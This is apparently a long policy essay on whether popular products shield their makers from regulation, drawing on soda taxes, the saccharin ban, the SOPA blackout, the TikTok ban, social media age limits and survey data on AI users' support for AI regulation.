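In November 2014, voters in Berkeley, California, approved a tax of one cent an ounce on sugary drinks. The industry spent about $2.4 million opposing it in a city of some 120,000 people, but only 24% of voters rejected it. Sales of taxed drinks later fell by 9.6%, according to research that Reynolds and colleagues cite. Berkeley is an unusually left-wing university city, so its vote is weak evidence about the rest of the country. But San Francisco, Oakland and Albany also voted for taxes in 2016, even though the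 industry's advertisements there called the measure a "grocery tax".

The companies then sought to override the cities at the state level, as Uber had done in Texas. In 2018 they qualified a statewide ballot measure that would have made it much harder for Californian cities to raise any tax. They withdrew it when the legislature agreed to ban new local taxes on soft drinks until 2031. Soda drinkers had been outvoted in four cities, and legislators gave way because the measure threatened cities' budgets.

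Britain's levy began in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24p on those with 8 grams or more. The government had announced the levy two years earlier, so companies had time to change their recipes. Peter Scarborough and colleagues found that by February 2019, 15% of the drinks they tracked were above the lower threshold, compared with the 49% they would have expected without the levy. Households bought about 10% less sugar in soft drinks, although the volume of soft drinks they bought did not fall.

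Some customers noticed when the manufacturer of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, cut its sugar. Fans hoarded bottles of the old recipe and gathered tens of thousands of signatures on a petition to save it. They addressed the petition to the manufacturer, and the levy stayed in place.

Cook County, which includes Chicago, kept its drinks tax for only four months. Its board split evenly over the tax in November 2016, and the board's president, Toni Preckwinkle, cast the deciding vote in favour. The tax took effect in August 2017, and 15 of the 17 commissioners had voted to repeal it by October. Lisa Powell and colleagues estimate that it reduced sales of taxed drinks by 21%, after allowing for people who shopped across the county line.

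Cook County's tax was about as high as Britain's top rate, so its size can't explain the repeal. A cent an ounce is about 34 cents a litre, or 26p at the exchange rate of the time, and Britain's top rate was 24p. But Cook County's shops added the tax at the till, where it put $1.44 on a twelve-pack of cans. It also covered diet drinks, so customers couldn't avoid it by switching to them. Preckwinkle had presented it mainly as a way to close a budget gap, whereas the British government had promised the money to school sport. In a 2012 American poll, 53% supported a tax on junk food when told the revenue would pay for programmes against obesity.

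The commissioners may have overestimated the tax's threat to their re-election. Preckwinkle won her next primary in March 2018 with about 60% of the vote, against an opponent who attacked her over the tax. Richard Boykin, who had led the campaign for repeal, lost his primary. But the tax had already been repealed by then, so voters had less reason to be angry about it.

### The sweetener that Congress saved

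In March 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin from food and drink after a Canadian study found bladder cancer in rats fed large amounts of it. The agency had little discretion, since the Delaney clause, a 1958 law, prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose. To reassure the public, the FDA said a person would have to drink 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' intake, and most people concluded that the ban was absurd.

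Shoppers emptied supermarket shelves, and a caller asked one Houston shop owner for 1,000 cases of Sweet'n Low. Representative Andrew Jacobs proposed a label warning that Canadians had found saccharin "dangerous to your rats' health". Time reported that two of every three letters and phone calls to some congressional offices that week were about saccharin.

The industry encouraged the protest. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984) reports that within a month its trade group, the Calorie Control Council, had spent close to $1 million on a campaign that included newspaper advertisements urging people to write to Congress. Soft drink companies warned legislators about jobs and broadcasters about lost advertising, and diabetes associations organised letters too. The mail is therefore a less reliable sign of spontaneous anger than the letters about the seat-belt interlock.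 But the stockpiling of diet soda suggests that many users really did dread losing it.

Eight years earlier, Americans had reacted differently when the FDA banned cyclamate, another sweetener, for the same reason. Cummings reports that 87% of people surveyed in 1969 felt grateful to the government for protecting them, and 18% thought it had exaggerated the danger. In 1977 only 16% felt grateful, and 69% thought the danger was exaggerated. Trust in government had fallen by then, after Vietnam and Watergate, but Cummings gives more weight to the lack of a substitute. People who lost cyclamate could switch to saccharin, but in 1977 no other approved sweetener was on sale. If so, dependence explains the difference better than fondness, since diet soda was popular both times.

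Congress settled the matter that November with the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977). The act placed an 18-month moratorium on any FDA ban of saccharin, ordered further research, and required a label saying that the product "may be hazardous to your health" and had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress kept extending the moratorium. *Sweets for the Sweet* (1997) calls the episode a "de facto national plebiscite", but only one side had $1 million to spend on it.

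The users turned out to be largely right. In 1984, Cummings thought new research had strengthened the case against saccharin. But scientists later found that high doses damaged rats' bladders through a process that doesn't occur in people, and studies of human users found no clear increase in cancer. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the warning label.

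The people who wrote to Congress knew how much they valued diet soda, but they had no way of knowing how rats' bladders differed from their own, so their letters were not a good way to assess cancer risks. If the first studies had been a reliable guide, people would have died because of the repeated delays. Congress did at least pair its concession with research that could have justified a ban later. Cummings wrote that studies had "virtually exonerated" cyclamate too, but its users had accepted the substitute, and it is still illegal in American food.

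### Ultra-processed food, advertising and food benefits

Concern has since moved from fat and sugar to ultra-processed food, meaning industrial products made with ingredients that home cooks rarely use. In December 2025 San Francisco sued several manufacturers to recover public health costs. The companies will find it harder to blame a city for its choices than to blame a consumer, and tobacco companies had the same difficulty when states sued them. The cheeseburger laws would probably block such a suit in many states, but California never passed one.

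Elsewhere, food companies' old defences against lawsuits still work. Oklahoma's legislature passed its cheeseburger law again in 2025, with the same text, after the state's courts had struck it down in 2013 for unrelated reasons. Brown reports that in August 2025 a federal judge in Pennsylvania, which has no such law, dismissed a claim that Kraft Heinz and other companies had made their food addictive, though the plaintiff has asked to try again. Companies also bring lawsuits of their own. An investigation led by Lighthouse Reports counted 239 suits against public health measures in several countries between 2010 and 2025, according to Where the Food Comes From's *Investigation Reveals How Big Food Uses Lawsuits To Fight Public Health Measures*.

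California passed a law in October 2025 to phase the most worrying ultra-processed foods out of school meals by 2035. The law covers what schools serve to children, for whom the personal responsibility argument has always been weakest, and adults can still eat these foods.

British ministers delayed both a rule that shoppers would notice and one they wouldn't. They planned to ban "buy one, get one free" offers on unhealthy food in England from October 2022, but postponed the ban until October 2025, citing the cost of living. They also postponed restrictions on advertising such food on television and online, from January 2023 to January 2026, and exempted advertisements that show only a brand. Few viewers can have wanted to keep the advertisements, so lobbying by food companies and broadcasters explains that delay better than fear of angering consumers.

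American states have begun to restrict some buyers directly. By the end of 2025 the federal government had allowed 18 states to stop people from buying soft drinks, sweets or similar products with food benefits, which about one American in eight receives. The first bans began in January 2026. Manufacturers can still sell the same products to everyone else, and the rules affect poorer customers, whose complaints legislators can more easily ignore.

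## Social media: companies that can call on their users

Defenders of saccharin had to buy newspaper advertisements and wait for people to write letters. A social media company can put a request on every user's screen on the day of a legislative vote, with a button that finds the right legislator. But messages that take seconds to send are weak evidence of how people will vote in an election. The company's product is also free, so users have no charges to resent. Users stand to lose contact with everyone else on the service, and they can't take those connections with them to a competitor.

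### The day Wikipedia went dark

In early 2012 Congress was considering two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the Protect IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. They would have let courts order American search engines, advertisers and payment companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills. A Senate committee had passed PIPA unanimously, and the full Senate seemed likely to approve it within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SOPA sent back to the drawing board in wake of Internet protests* (2012).

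On 18 January the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles for 24 hours with a dark page about the bills and a tool for looking up representatives. The Signpost (2012), Wikipedia's own newspaper, reports that readers opened the page explaining the bills more than 162 million times and that over eight million people looked up their representatives. That is about one search for every 20 page views, and nobody knows how many of those people then called or wrote. *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill* (Abrams, 2012) reports that Google's petition gathered more than seven million names. The digital rights group EFF says it helped users send over a million emails.

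ProPublica, a news organisation, was keeping a list of where members of Congress stood.

| Position on the bills | Before the blackout | The next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | (not yet a category) | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

ProPublica found nobody who came out in favour of the bills that day. On 20 January the leaders of both chambers postponed action, and Congress never voted on either bill.

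The change in a single day is strong evidence that the users' protest mattered, though it wasn't the only cause. Technology companies had lobbied against the bills for weeks, as Silicon UK notes, and the White House had criticised the bills a few days earlier. But PIPA had looked safe despite that lobbying, and the studios had lobbyists too.

It helped that most members had never taken a public position, so they could oppose the bills without going back on their word. Lawmakers also couldn't easily dismiss the blackout as a company's stunt, because Wikipedia is a charity and about 1,800 of its volunteers had joined the discussion that approved it. Still, the bills wouldn't have closed Wikipedia. Like Uber's button in New York, the blackout showed users a loss that the proposed rules might never have caused.

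### India counts the form letters

Facebook's campaign for Free Basics in India failed, although it produced nearly four times as many comments as its organised opponents did. Facebook asked its users to send a form letter to the telecoms regulator, TRAI, according to BuzzFeed News' *Brutal Letter To Facebook Shows Indian Regulators Are Fed Up*. TRAI's *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016) counts about 2.4 million comments in total. More than 1.35 million came through an address set up to support Free Basics, and another 544,000 through Facebook's mail system. About 484,000 came through Save the Internet, the main group opposing the service, and similar forums.

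However, the regulator had asked whether telecoms companies should be allowed to charge different prices for different online content, not whether people liked Free Basics. Of the comments sent through Facebook's mail system, it found only one that answered its questions. Most of the comments from Save the Internet were also form letters, but they addressed the questions.

In February 2016 TRAI (2016) banned telecoms companies from charging different prices for different content, except for emergency services. It said a general ban would give companies more certainty than investigating each offer, and would cost less to enforce.

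Few of the people who pressed Facebook's button had much to lose, because they were already online and Free Basics was meant for people without internet access. Facebook couldn't reach those people through an app. The campaign was therefore better evidence of Facebook's reach than of people's dependence on Free Basics.

### TikTok asks its users to call Congress

TikTok's users had much more at stake in March 2024, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee was about to vote on a bill that would require the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or have it removed from American app stores. TikTok showed users a notice about a "total ban", asked for their ZIP codes and directed them to call their representatives and "tell them to vote NO", according to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024). In the notice, TikTok claimed that the government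 was about to strip 170 million Americans of their right to free expression, Fortune (2024) reported.

There is no reliable count of the calls, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *TikTok floods Congress with complaints over a potential ban*, puts them at hundreds if not thousands. They overwhelmed some offices, which turned off their phones. The committee approved the bill that afternoon by 50 votes to none.

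The bill's authors complained that TikTok had misrepresented it, since a sale would keep the app available (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign*, 2024). One of them, Raja Krishnamoorthi, also said that TikTok had used geolocation to get children to call Congress. Axios initially reported the use of geolocation but corrected its story because users had entered their ZIP codes themselves.

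Even so, the calls gave the bill's supporters an argument. They feared that a company under Chinese influence could steer American opinion, and TikTok had just prompted a large number of Americans to lobby Congress within hours. Uber had not faced this problem when it flooded City Hall. One Republican aide told Axios that TikTok's campaign was backfiring. The unanimous vote doesn't prove this. The bill already had sponsors in both parties and the White House had helped to draft it, so the calls, though they failed to stop it, may not have won it any votes.

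The full House passed the bill the following week by 352 to 65. Congress then attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed on 24 April. The original bill allowed about 165 days for a sale, so the deadline would have fallen in early October, a month before the presidential election. The final law allowed 270 days, until 19 January 2025. Senators who asked for the extension said a sale would take time, but the extension also meant that no voter would lose the app before voting. Biden's campaign had joined TikTok that February to reach young people.

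### What users and non-users thought

Americans' support for a TikTok ban was falling while Congress wrote the law. The figures below come from several Pew Research Center surveys that asked whether the government should ban TikTok, reported in *Support for a U.S. TikTok ban continues to decline* (McClain and Dawson, 2024) and *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (McClain, 2025).

| Support for a ban | March 2023 | Summer 2024 | Early 2025 |
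|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 32% | 34% |
| TikTok users | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| Non-users | 60% | 42% | 45% |

Using the app is clearly associated with opposing a ban. YouGov likewise found in March 2024 that TikTok use, and not age alone, was behind the opposition. But the spread of the app explains little of the fall in support. If u is the share of adults who use TikTok, the March 2023 figures imply

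0.19u + 0.60(1 − u) = 0.50

which makes u about 24%. The same sum for summer 2024 gives about 31%. If users and non-users had both kept their 2023 opinions, this growth would have reduced support from 50% to about 47%. The other 15 points of the fall came from changes of opinion within the two groups, and non-users, who had no app to lose, changed their minds the most.

In early 2025, 32% of Americans opposed a TikTok ban and 33% weren't sure. About three-quarters of opponents, whether or not they used TikTok, gave free speech as a major reason. Among opponents who used TikTok, 76% also called the information and entertainment it provided a major reason, compared with 37% of those who didn't use it. So attachment to the product was mostly limited to users, but both groups shared a concern for free speech that would apply even to an unpopular app.

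### The law that nobody enforced

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. It accepted that TikTok mattered to the people who used it to express themselves, but held that the government could act to stop China from collecting data about Americans. TikTok shut down its app in the United States the following night. It restored service about half a day later, after Donald Trump, who was to take office on 20 January, promised to delay enforcement. TikTok thanked him by name in its message to returning users.

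Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. Techdirt's *The TikTok ‘Ban’ Continues To Be One Of The Biggest Turds* (2025) notes that the app was still widely available that November.

Trump had tried to force a sale in 2020 but later changed his mind. In December 2024 he said he had a "warm spot" for TikTok because he believed it had helped him win young voters. He also had other reasons to be lenient. Jeff Yass, a large Republican donor, had a stake in ByteDance through his investment firm, and TikTok was a useful bargaining point in trade talks with China. TikTok's popularity probably counted for more at this stage than at any earlier one, since Trump had seen the app shut down and could take credit for its return. But slightly more Americans supported a ban than opposed it, so he wasn't giving in to a majority.

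In January 2026 investors including Oracle and Silver Lake took control of TikTok's American business, as China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) describes. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) notes that users never had to switch to a new app. That August the White House cited the new owners when it ended the ban on TikTok on government devices, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026).

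ByteDance lost control of a valuable business in the settlement, but users went without the app for less than a day. Politicians who fear a product's users can still be hard on its owner if they find a remedy that leaves the product intact.

### Sudden bans in India and Nepal

Some governments have banned popular apps. On 29 June 2020 India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, two weeks after Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash. TikTok had about 200 million users in India, its largest market outside China. Some of them earned a living from it, yet there was no serious unrest, and the government made the ban permanent the next year.

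In Nepal, by contrast, the government ordered internet providers on 4 September 2025 to block 26 platforms that had failed to register with the authorities, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and YouTube. Young people protested in large numbers in Kathmandu on 8 September, and police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day as crowds burned the parliament building. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

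Nationalism helps to explain why Indians accepted the TikTok ban, which their government could present as a response to an attack. The ban also took effect almost at once, so TikTok had no vote to campaign against. Nepal's government had no foreign enemy to point to, and many Nepalis were already furious about corruption. In the weeks before the protests they had been sharing videos of politicians' children on expensive holidays, and the ban looked like an attempt to silence them. Losing the apps does not by itself explain why Nepalis overthrew their government.

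Substitutes probably mattered too. Indians who lost TikTok still had YouTube and Instagram, which both soon offered similar short videos. Nepalis lost most of their ways of keeping in touch all at once, in a country where millions of families have relatives working abroad. Nepal's earlier ban on TikTok alone, from November 2023 to August 2024, drew a much weaker reaction. Similarly, cyclamate users could switch to saccharin, but saccharin users had no substitute.

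### Using a product and wishing it away

People may depend on social media without liking what it does to them. In 2024 the Harris Poll asked Americans aged 18 to 27 which products they wished no one had invented, and 47% named TikTok, though many of them presumably used it every day.

An experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth helps to explain this. For a 2023 working paper, they asked more than 1,000 American university students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. The average answer was $59 for TikTok users and $47 for Instagram users. By the usual methods of economics, these are valuable products that their users get for free.

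The researchers then asked what the students would want if nearly everyone at their university deactivated at the same time. On average, TikTok users would pay $28 for this, even though they would lose the app too, and Instagram users would pay $10. About two-thirds of TikTok users and almost half of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform.

For TikTok, count the present situation, with everyone on the app, as zero:

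- Being off the app while others stay on it: −$59
- Being off the app when everyone is off it: +$28

The $87 difference is the value students place on not being left out. Each student stays because the others do, which Bursztyn and colleagues call a product market trap. A student could sensibly refuse to quit alone and still vote for a rule that made everyone quit.

The experiment's second choice was less realistic than the first, since it would take effect only if most of the students at a university were recruited. Students may also care more than other adults about missing what their friends are doing. Pew's surveys seem to conflict with the experiment, because only 12% of TikTok users supported a ban in early 2025. But the two results may be compatible, since Pew asked about a permanent government ban, which many people saw as censorship, whereas the experiment offered a month off with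 fellow students. Users who would like to leave together might not support a law that forces them to.

This differs from the smoker's problem of struggling to carry out her own plans. A student who can easily resist TikTok may still stay on it to avoid being left out. In both cases, politicians can learn very little from heavy use about whether users want the product protected.

### When users stopped trusting the companies

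A company can lose its users' support in a scandal even if few of them leave. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 with maximum fines of 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. Snowden's disclosures about the big internet companies followed in June 2013. Culpepper and Thelen cite research by Agustín Rossi, who found that coverage of internet privacy in large European newspapers jumped afterwards. In March 2014 the European Parliament voted for fines of up to 5%, and the final law set the limit at 4%.

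Europeans kept using Google and Facebook, but they came to see the companies as working with foreign spies, so a politician could attack the companies and claim to be defending their users. European legislators also had little reason to worry about losing jobs at home, because the largest companies were American. The law didn't take any service away. Users mostly noticed the growing number of requests for consent. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to reduce this nuisance.

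The Cambridge Analytica scandal did similar damage to Facebook. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that the quiz affected up to 87 million users. In a poll that October, only 22% of Americans said they trusted Facebook a lot or a fair amount with their data, compared with 49% for Amazon. Yet the number of people using Facebook daily in the United States and Canada barely changed that year.

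In June 2018 California passed a law that let residents see the data a company held about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Culpepper and Thelen stress that the bill went from draft to law in a week and connect this speed to the scandal, but legislators also faced a deadline. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered more than 600,000 signatures to put a stricter privacy measure on the November ballot, and promised to withdraw it if legislators passed a privacy law by 28 June. Technology companies preferred the bill because the legislature could amend it later. The same deadline for withdrawing ballot measures had led to the soft drink companies' deal on local taxes.

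Mactaggart had started his campaign before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but the scandal made the campaign harder to fight, and Facebook stopped funding the opposition that April. Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, for two days but passed no general privacy law.

### Rules for children

Australia went much further than privacy laws, which leave the product available to everyone. In November 2024, its parliament voted to stop children under 16 from having accounts on the main platforms. From 10 December 2025, companies that didn't take reasonable steps to keep them off faced fines of up to A$49.5 million, though children and parents faced no penalty. In a YouGov poll just before the vote, 77% of Australians supported the law, up from 61% that August.

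As with a generational tobacco ban, the people who would lose the product were too young to vote. Their parents could vote, and many faced a version of the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. A parent who takes away one child's account may leave her alone while her friends talk online, but a law that removes all children's accounts doesn't single her out. Most adults hardly noticed the Australian rule, because platforms could often estimate a user's age from information they already had.

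By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16. Some children evidently had several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another with a false age. The count therefore shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children stayed off the platforms or whether those who did were happier.

Other governments moved toward age limits before the outcome was known. Denmark's government reached a cross-party agreement in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15. Malaysia announced a limit of 16 the same month, France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026, and Spain's prime minister promised one of 16 in February. Britain began consulting on a similar ban, as English, Posthofen and colleagues note in a survey of technology opinion for YouGov.

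American adults also favour rules on children's use of social media. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81% said that platforms should have to get parents' consent before letting a minor open an account. Only 46% of teenagers agreed, which again shows that the people a rule restricts are less likely to support it. Utah passed the first state law requiring such consent in 2023, and many other states have since set age limits or restricted features designed to keep children online. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged these laws as violations of free speech, often successfully. But in November 2025 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce a law that bars children under 14 from holding accounts on some platforms.

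Juries have also ruled against the companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. A Los Angeles jury then found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling, rather than particular posts, partly to avoid the federal law that shields platforms from many lawsuits.

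### Why Congress has done so little

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. It also protects websites that remove material in good faith. Congress passed it in 1996, before Google or Facebook existed, so the popularity of today's platforms can't explain why it became law, though it might help explain why the law has survived.

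Failed bills suggest that causes other than fear of users matter more. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the House floor. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors, but House leaders didn't bring it to a vote. Neither bill would have taken much away from most adult users. If fear of users were the main obstacle, these bills should have passed much more easily than the one that threatened to remove TikTok, yet only the TikTok bill became law.

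Free speech law explains part of this. Courts have blocked many state rules about what children can see, and House leaders cited the risk of censorship as a reason for holding back the Senate's child safety bill. Free speech law explains less well why there is no federal privacy law, because California's has been in force since 2020. The federal privacy bill ran into a dispute over whether it should override stronger state laws, and Californian Democrats objected that it would weaken their state's law.

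Lobbying plays a role in keeping regulation light. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and companies need only one committee chair or party leader to stop a bill. Disagreement between the parties makes bills easier to stop. Many Republicans want to change Section 230 because they think platforms remove too much content, while many Democrats think they remove too little. When the parties agree, the companies' influence looks much smaller. In 2018 Congress made an exception to Section 230 for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking, with only two senators voting against it. A 2025 law gives platforms 48 hours after a request to take down intimate images published without consent.

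Popularity seems to have mattered more when companies could warn users that they would lose something. In 2022 a bipartisan majority of a Senate committee approved a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Trade groups that Amazon and Google belonged to ran advertisements warning that the bill would ruin services such as Amazon Prime's free delivery. The full Senate never voted on it, though the advertisements may not be the reason, since the same groups also spent heavily on ordinary lobbying.

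Opinion in Australia is a further reason to doubt that contented users explain the weak US federal rules. In surveys from late 2025, English and colleagues found that 48% of Americans wanted tighter regulation of social media and only 5% thought it was already too tight. The figures for Australia were 47% and 9%. Some Australians may have been satisfied because their government had already acted. But Australia's parliament had passed the age limit about a week after the government introduced it. Both main parties supported the limit, and the country had no First Amendment to satisfy and no large platform company of its own to protect.

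## Do people who use AI want less regulation of it?

Americans who used TikTok were much less likely than other Americans to support a government ban on it. If the same pattern holds for AI assistants, support for regulating AI should shrink as more people use them. So far, heavy AI users are almost as likely as everyone else to want regulation, though most survey questions have been about rules that would have little downside for them.

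### Many users, few of them paying

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About half used AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so every day. Some 44% used OpenAI's ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, and about a quarter used Google's Gemini.

Surveys that ask whether people have ever tried AI get higher figures. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024 (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*). Only 27% used AI every day, which is close to Pew's figure.

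In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that only about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a paid subscription. But people can value a product they don't pay for. That year the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American users of generative AI would want $98, on average, to give it up for a month.

In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. A worker who has to use an AI tool may depend on it without liking it, and has little reason to defend the company that makes it.

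### Heavy users are more hopeful but still want rules

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has some of the best figures for comparing AI users with non-users. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It classed people who hadn't used AI in the past month as non-users, those who had used it up to a few times as light users, and those who had used it many times or almost every day as heavy users. It asked them whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and how they thought AI would affect the country over the next ten years.

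| Share who said | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI will be bad for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
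| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were eight points less likely than non-users to say the government had done too little, but they were also less likely to say it had done too much. More of them said it had done about the right amount. The United States had no general federal law on AI safety at the time, so people who gave that answer were content with light regulation. Heavy users who said "too much" made up only about 2% of all adults (6% of the 34% who were heavy users). A company trying to rally its heaviest users against AI regulation in general would find about ten who thought the government had done too little for every one who thought it had done too much.

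The lower rows of the table help explain this. Heavy users were much more optimistic about AI overall and about education, perhaps because they found it useful for learning. But they were as pessimistic about jobs and privacy as people who never used it. Someone who enjoys using ChatGPT at work can still expect it to put colleagues out of a job, just as Danish passengers could like Uber and still want its drivers to pay tax.

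Users and non-users differed more about medical research than about any other subject. In a spring Annenberg survey, 72% of heavy users expected AI to be good for it, compared with 31% of non-users. A company opposing a rule that would delay new models might therefore do better to warn users about delayed cures than to praise its chatbot.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found a similar pattern in an October 2026 poll, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Among frequent users of AI, 40% felt more hopeful than anxious about it, compared with 11% of people who used it rarely or never. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of those who said they loved AI. Among all Americans, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

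Comparing frequent users with all Americans understates the gap between frequent users and everyone else, because the total includes the frequent users. If about a third of Navigator's respondents were frequent users, as in Annenberg's survey, then 68% of the rest wanted more regulation, and the gap would be six points, close to Annenberg's.

Johns Hopkins researchers also found in spring 2026 that people who used AI felt much warmer towards it, but daily users still wanted rules. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, nearly the same as the 50% of all adults.

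These gaps are much smaller than the 33-point gap over banning TikTok, but a ban would have taken the app away from its users, while "more regulation" of AI sounds like a burden on companies. Smokers, too, differed from non-smokers mainly over rules that restricted smoking.

People may also have had different rules in mind. When Pew asked people what technology they first associated with AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Someone who wants more regulation could be thinking of faked videos or children's safety, and may have no opinion on whether a developer should need approval before releasing its most capable model.

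### If everyone became a heavy user

Annenberg's figures allow a rough estimate of how much support for regulation could fall as AI spreads. In the summer survey, 21% of adults were non-users, 45% were light users and 34% were heavy users. The share who said the government had done too little was therefore

(0.21 × 71%) + (0.45 × 70%) + (0.34 × 63%) ≈ 68%

If everyone became a heavy user and adopted heavy users' opinions, overall support would fall five points, to 63%. In the spring survey, support was also five points lower among heavy users, at 60% compared with 65% overall.

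Even five points is an extreme case, since most people who don't use chatbots don't plan to start. About seven in ten non-users in Pew's survey said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and most of them gave lack of interest as a major reason. If every non-user in Annenberg's survey became a light user instead, the total would still round to 68%. Heavy users can also cut back. The share of Annenberg's respondents who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer.

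The calculation assumes that using AI causes the difference in opinion. That difference may not be real, because the summer gap between non-users and heavy users has a margin of error of about nine points. In the spring, however, heavy users were ten points less likely than light users to say "too little", which is harder to attribute to chance. Most of the same people answered both surveys, so the second survey doesn't fully confirm the first.

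If the difference is real, age may explain some of it. People aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to be heavy users (46%) and the least likely to say the government had done too little (64%). Among those over 65, 21% were heavy users and 70% said the government had done too little. But adults under 30 don't fit the pattern. More than a third of them were heavy users, and they were the most likely to say the government had done too little (74%).

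Education may hide part of the effect of using AI on support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that support for regulating AI rose with education, income and knowledge of AI. Graduates also tend to use AI more. If education makes them favour regulation more while using AI makes them favour it less, a simple comparison of users with non-users will underestimate the effect of use.

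Opinion differs much more by party than by use. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI. But about a third of each party were heavy users, so party can't explain much of the gap between users and non-users.

Prior enthusiasm is harder to rule out, because people who were already keen on new technology probably tried AI first. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses Pew data to relate AI use to attitudes, but acknowledges that one survey can't show whether use shapes attitudes or the reverse.

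Opinions about regulation also have sources other than AI use. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a German survey from June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on respondents' politics and their views of the European Union's planned rules. Many of them must have formed their opinions before they had much experience of chatbots.

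### Does using AI change people's minds?

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened over the past two years, even as they have used it more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, who use chatbots more than older adults do, that share rose from 36% to 47%. Navigator found that support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026.

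These trends count against the idea that familiarity quickly wins people over, but they can't rule out a small effect. If another 10% of adults went from never using AI to using it heavily, and each group's opinions stayed as Annenberg found them, support for more regulation would fall by only 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 points. Fear of losing jobs or news of a serious security breach could easily hide a change of that size.

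A better test would follow the same people as they took up AI. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and the summer, but it compares the overall results of the two surveys and doesn't examine whether people whose use of AI changed also changed their opinions. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed employees of a state transport department before and after eight weeks of using Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The researchers measured how useful, easy to use and trustworthy the employees found Copilot and whether they intended to keep using it, but not their views on AI policy.

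Experiments can control for prior enthusiasm by randomly assigning who gets AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into small online discussion groups. Some groups had an AI tool, such as a chat assistant or suggested replies, and others had none. Each person joined three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The tools led people to write longer comments, but participants didn't find the discussions any better, and found them worse with some tools. The researchers also asked participants about AI regulation before and after the discussions. But half an hour with a writing aid is a poor substitute for months of relying on an assistant, so even a clear result wouldn't settle the question.

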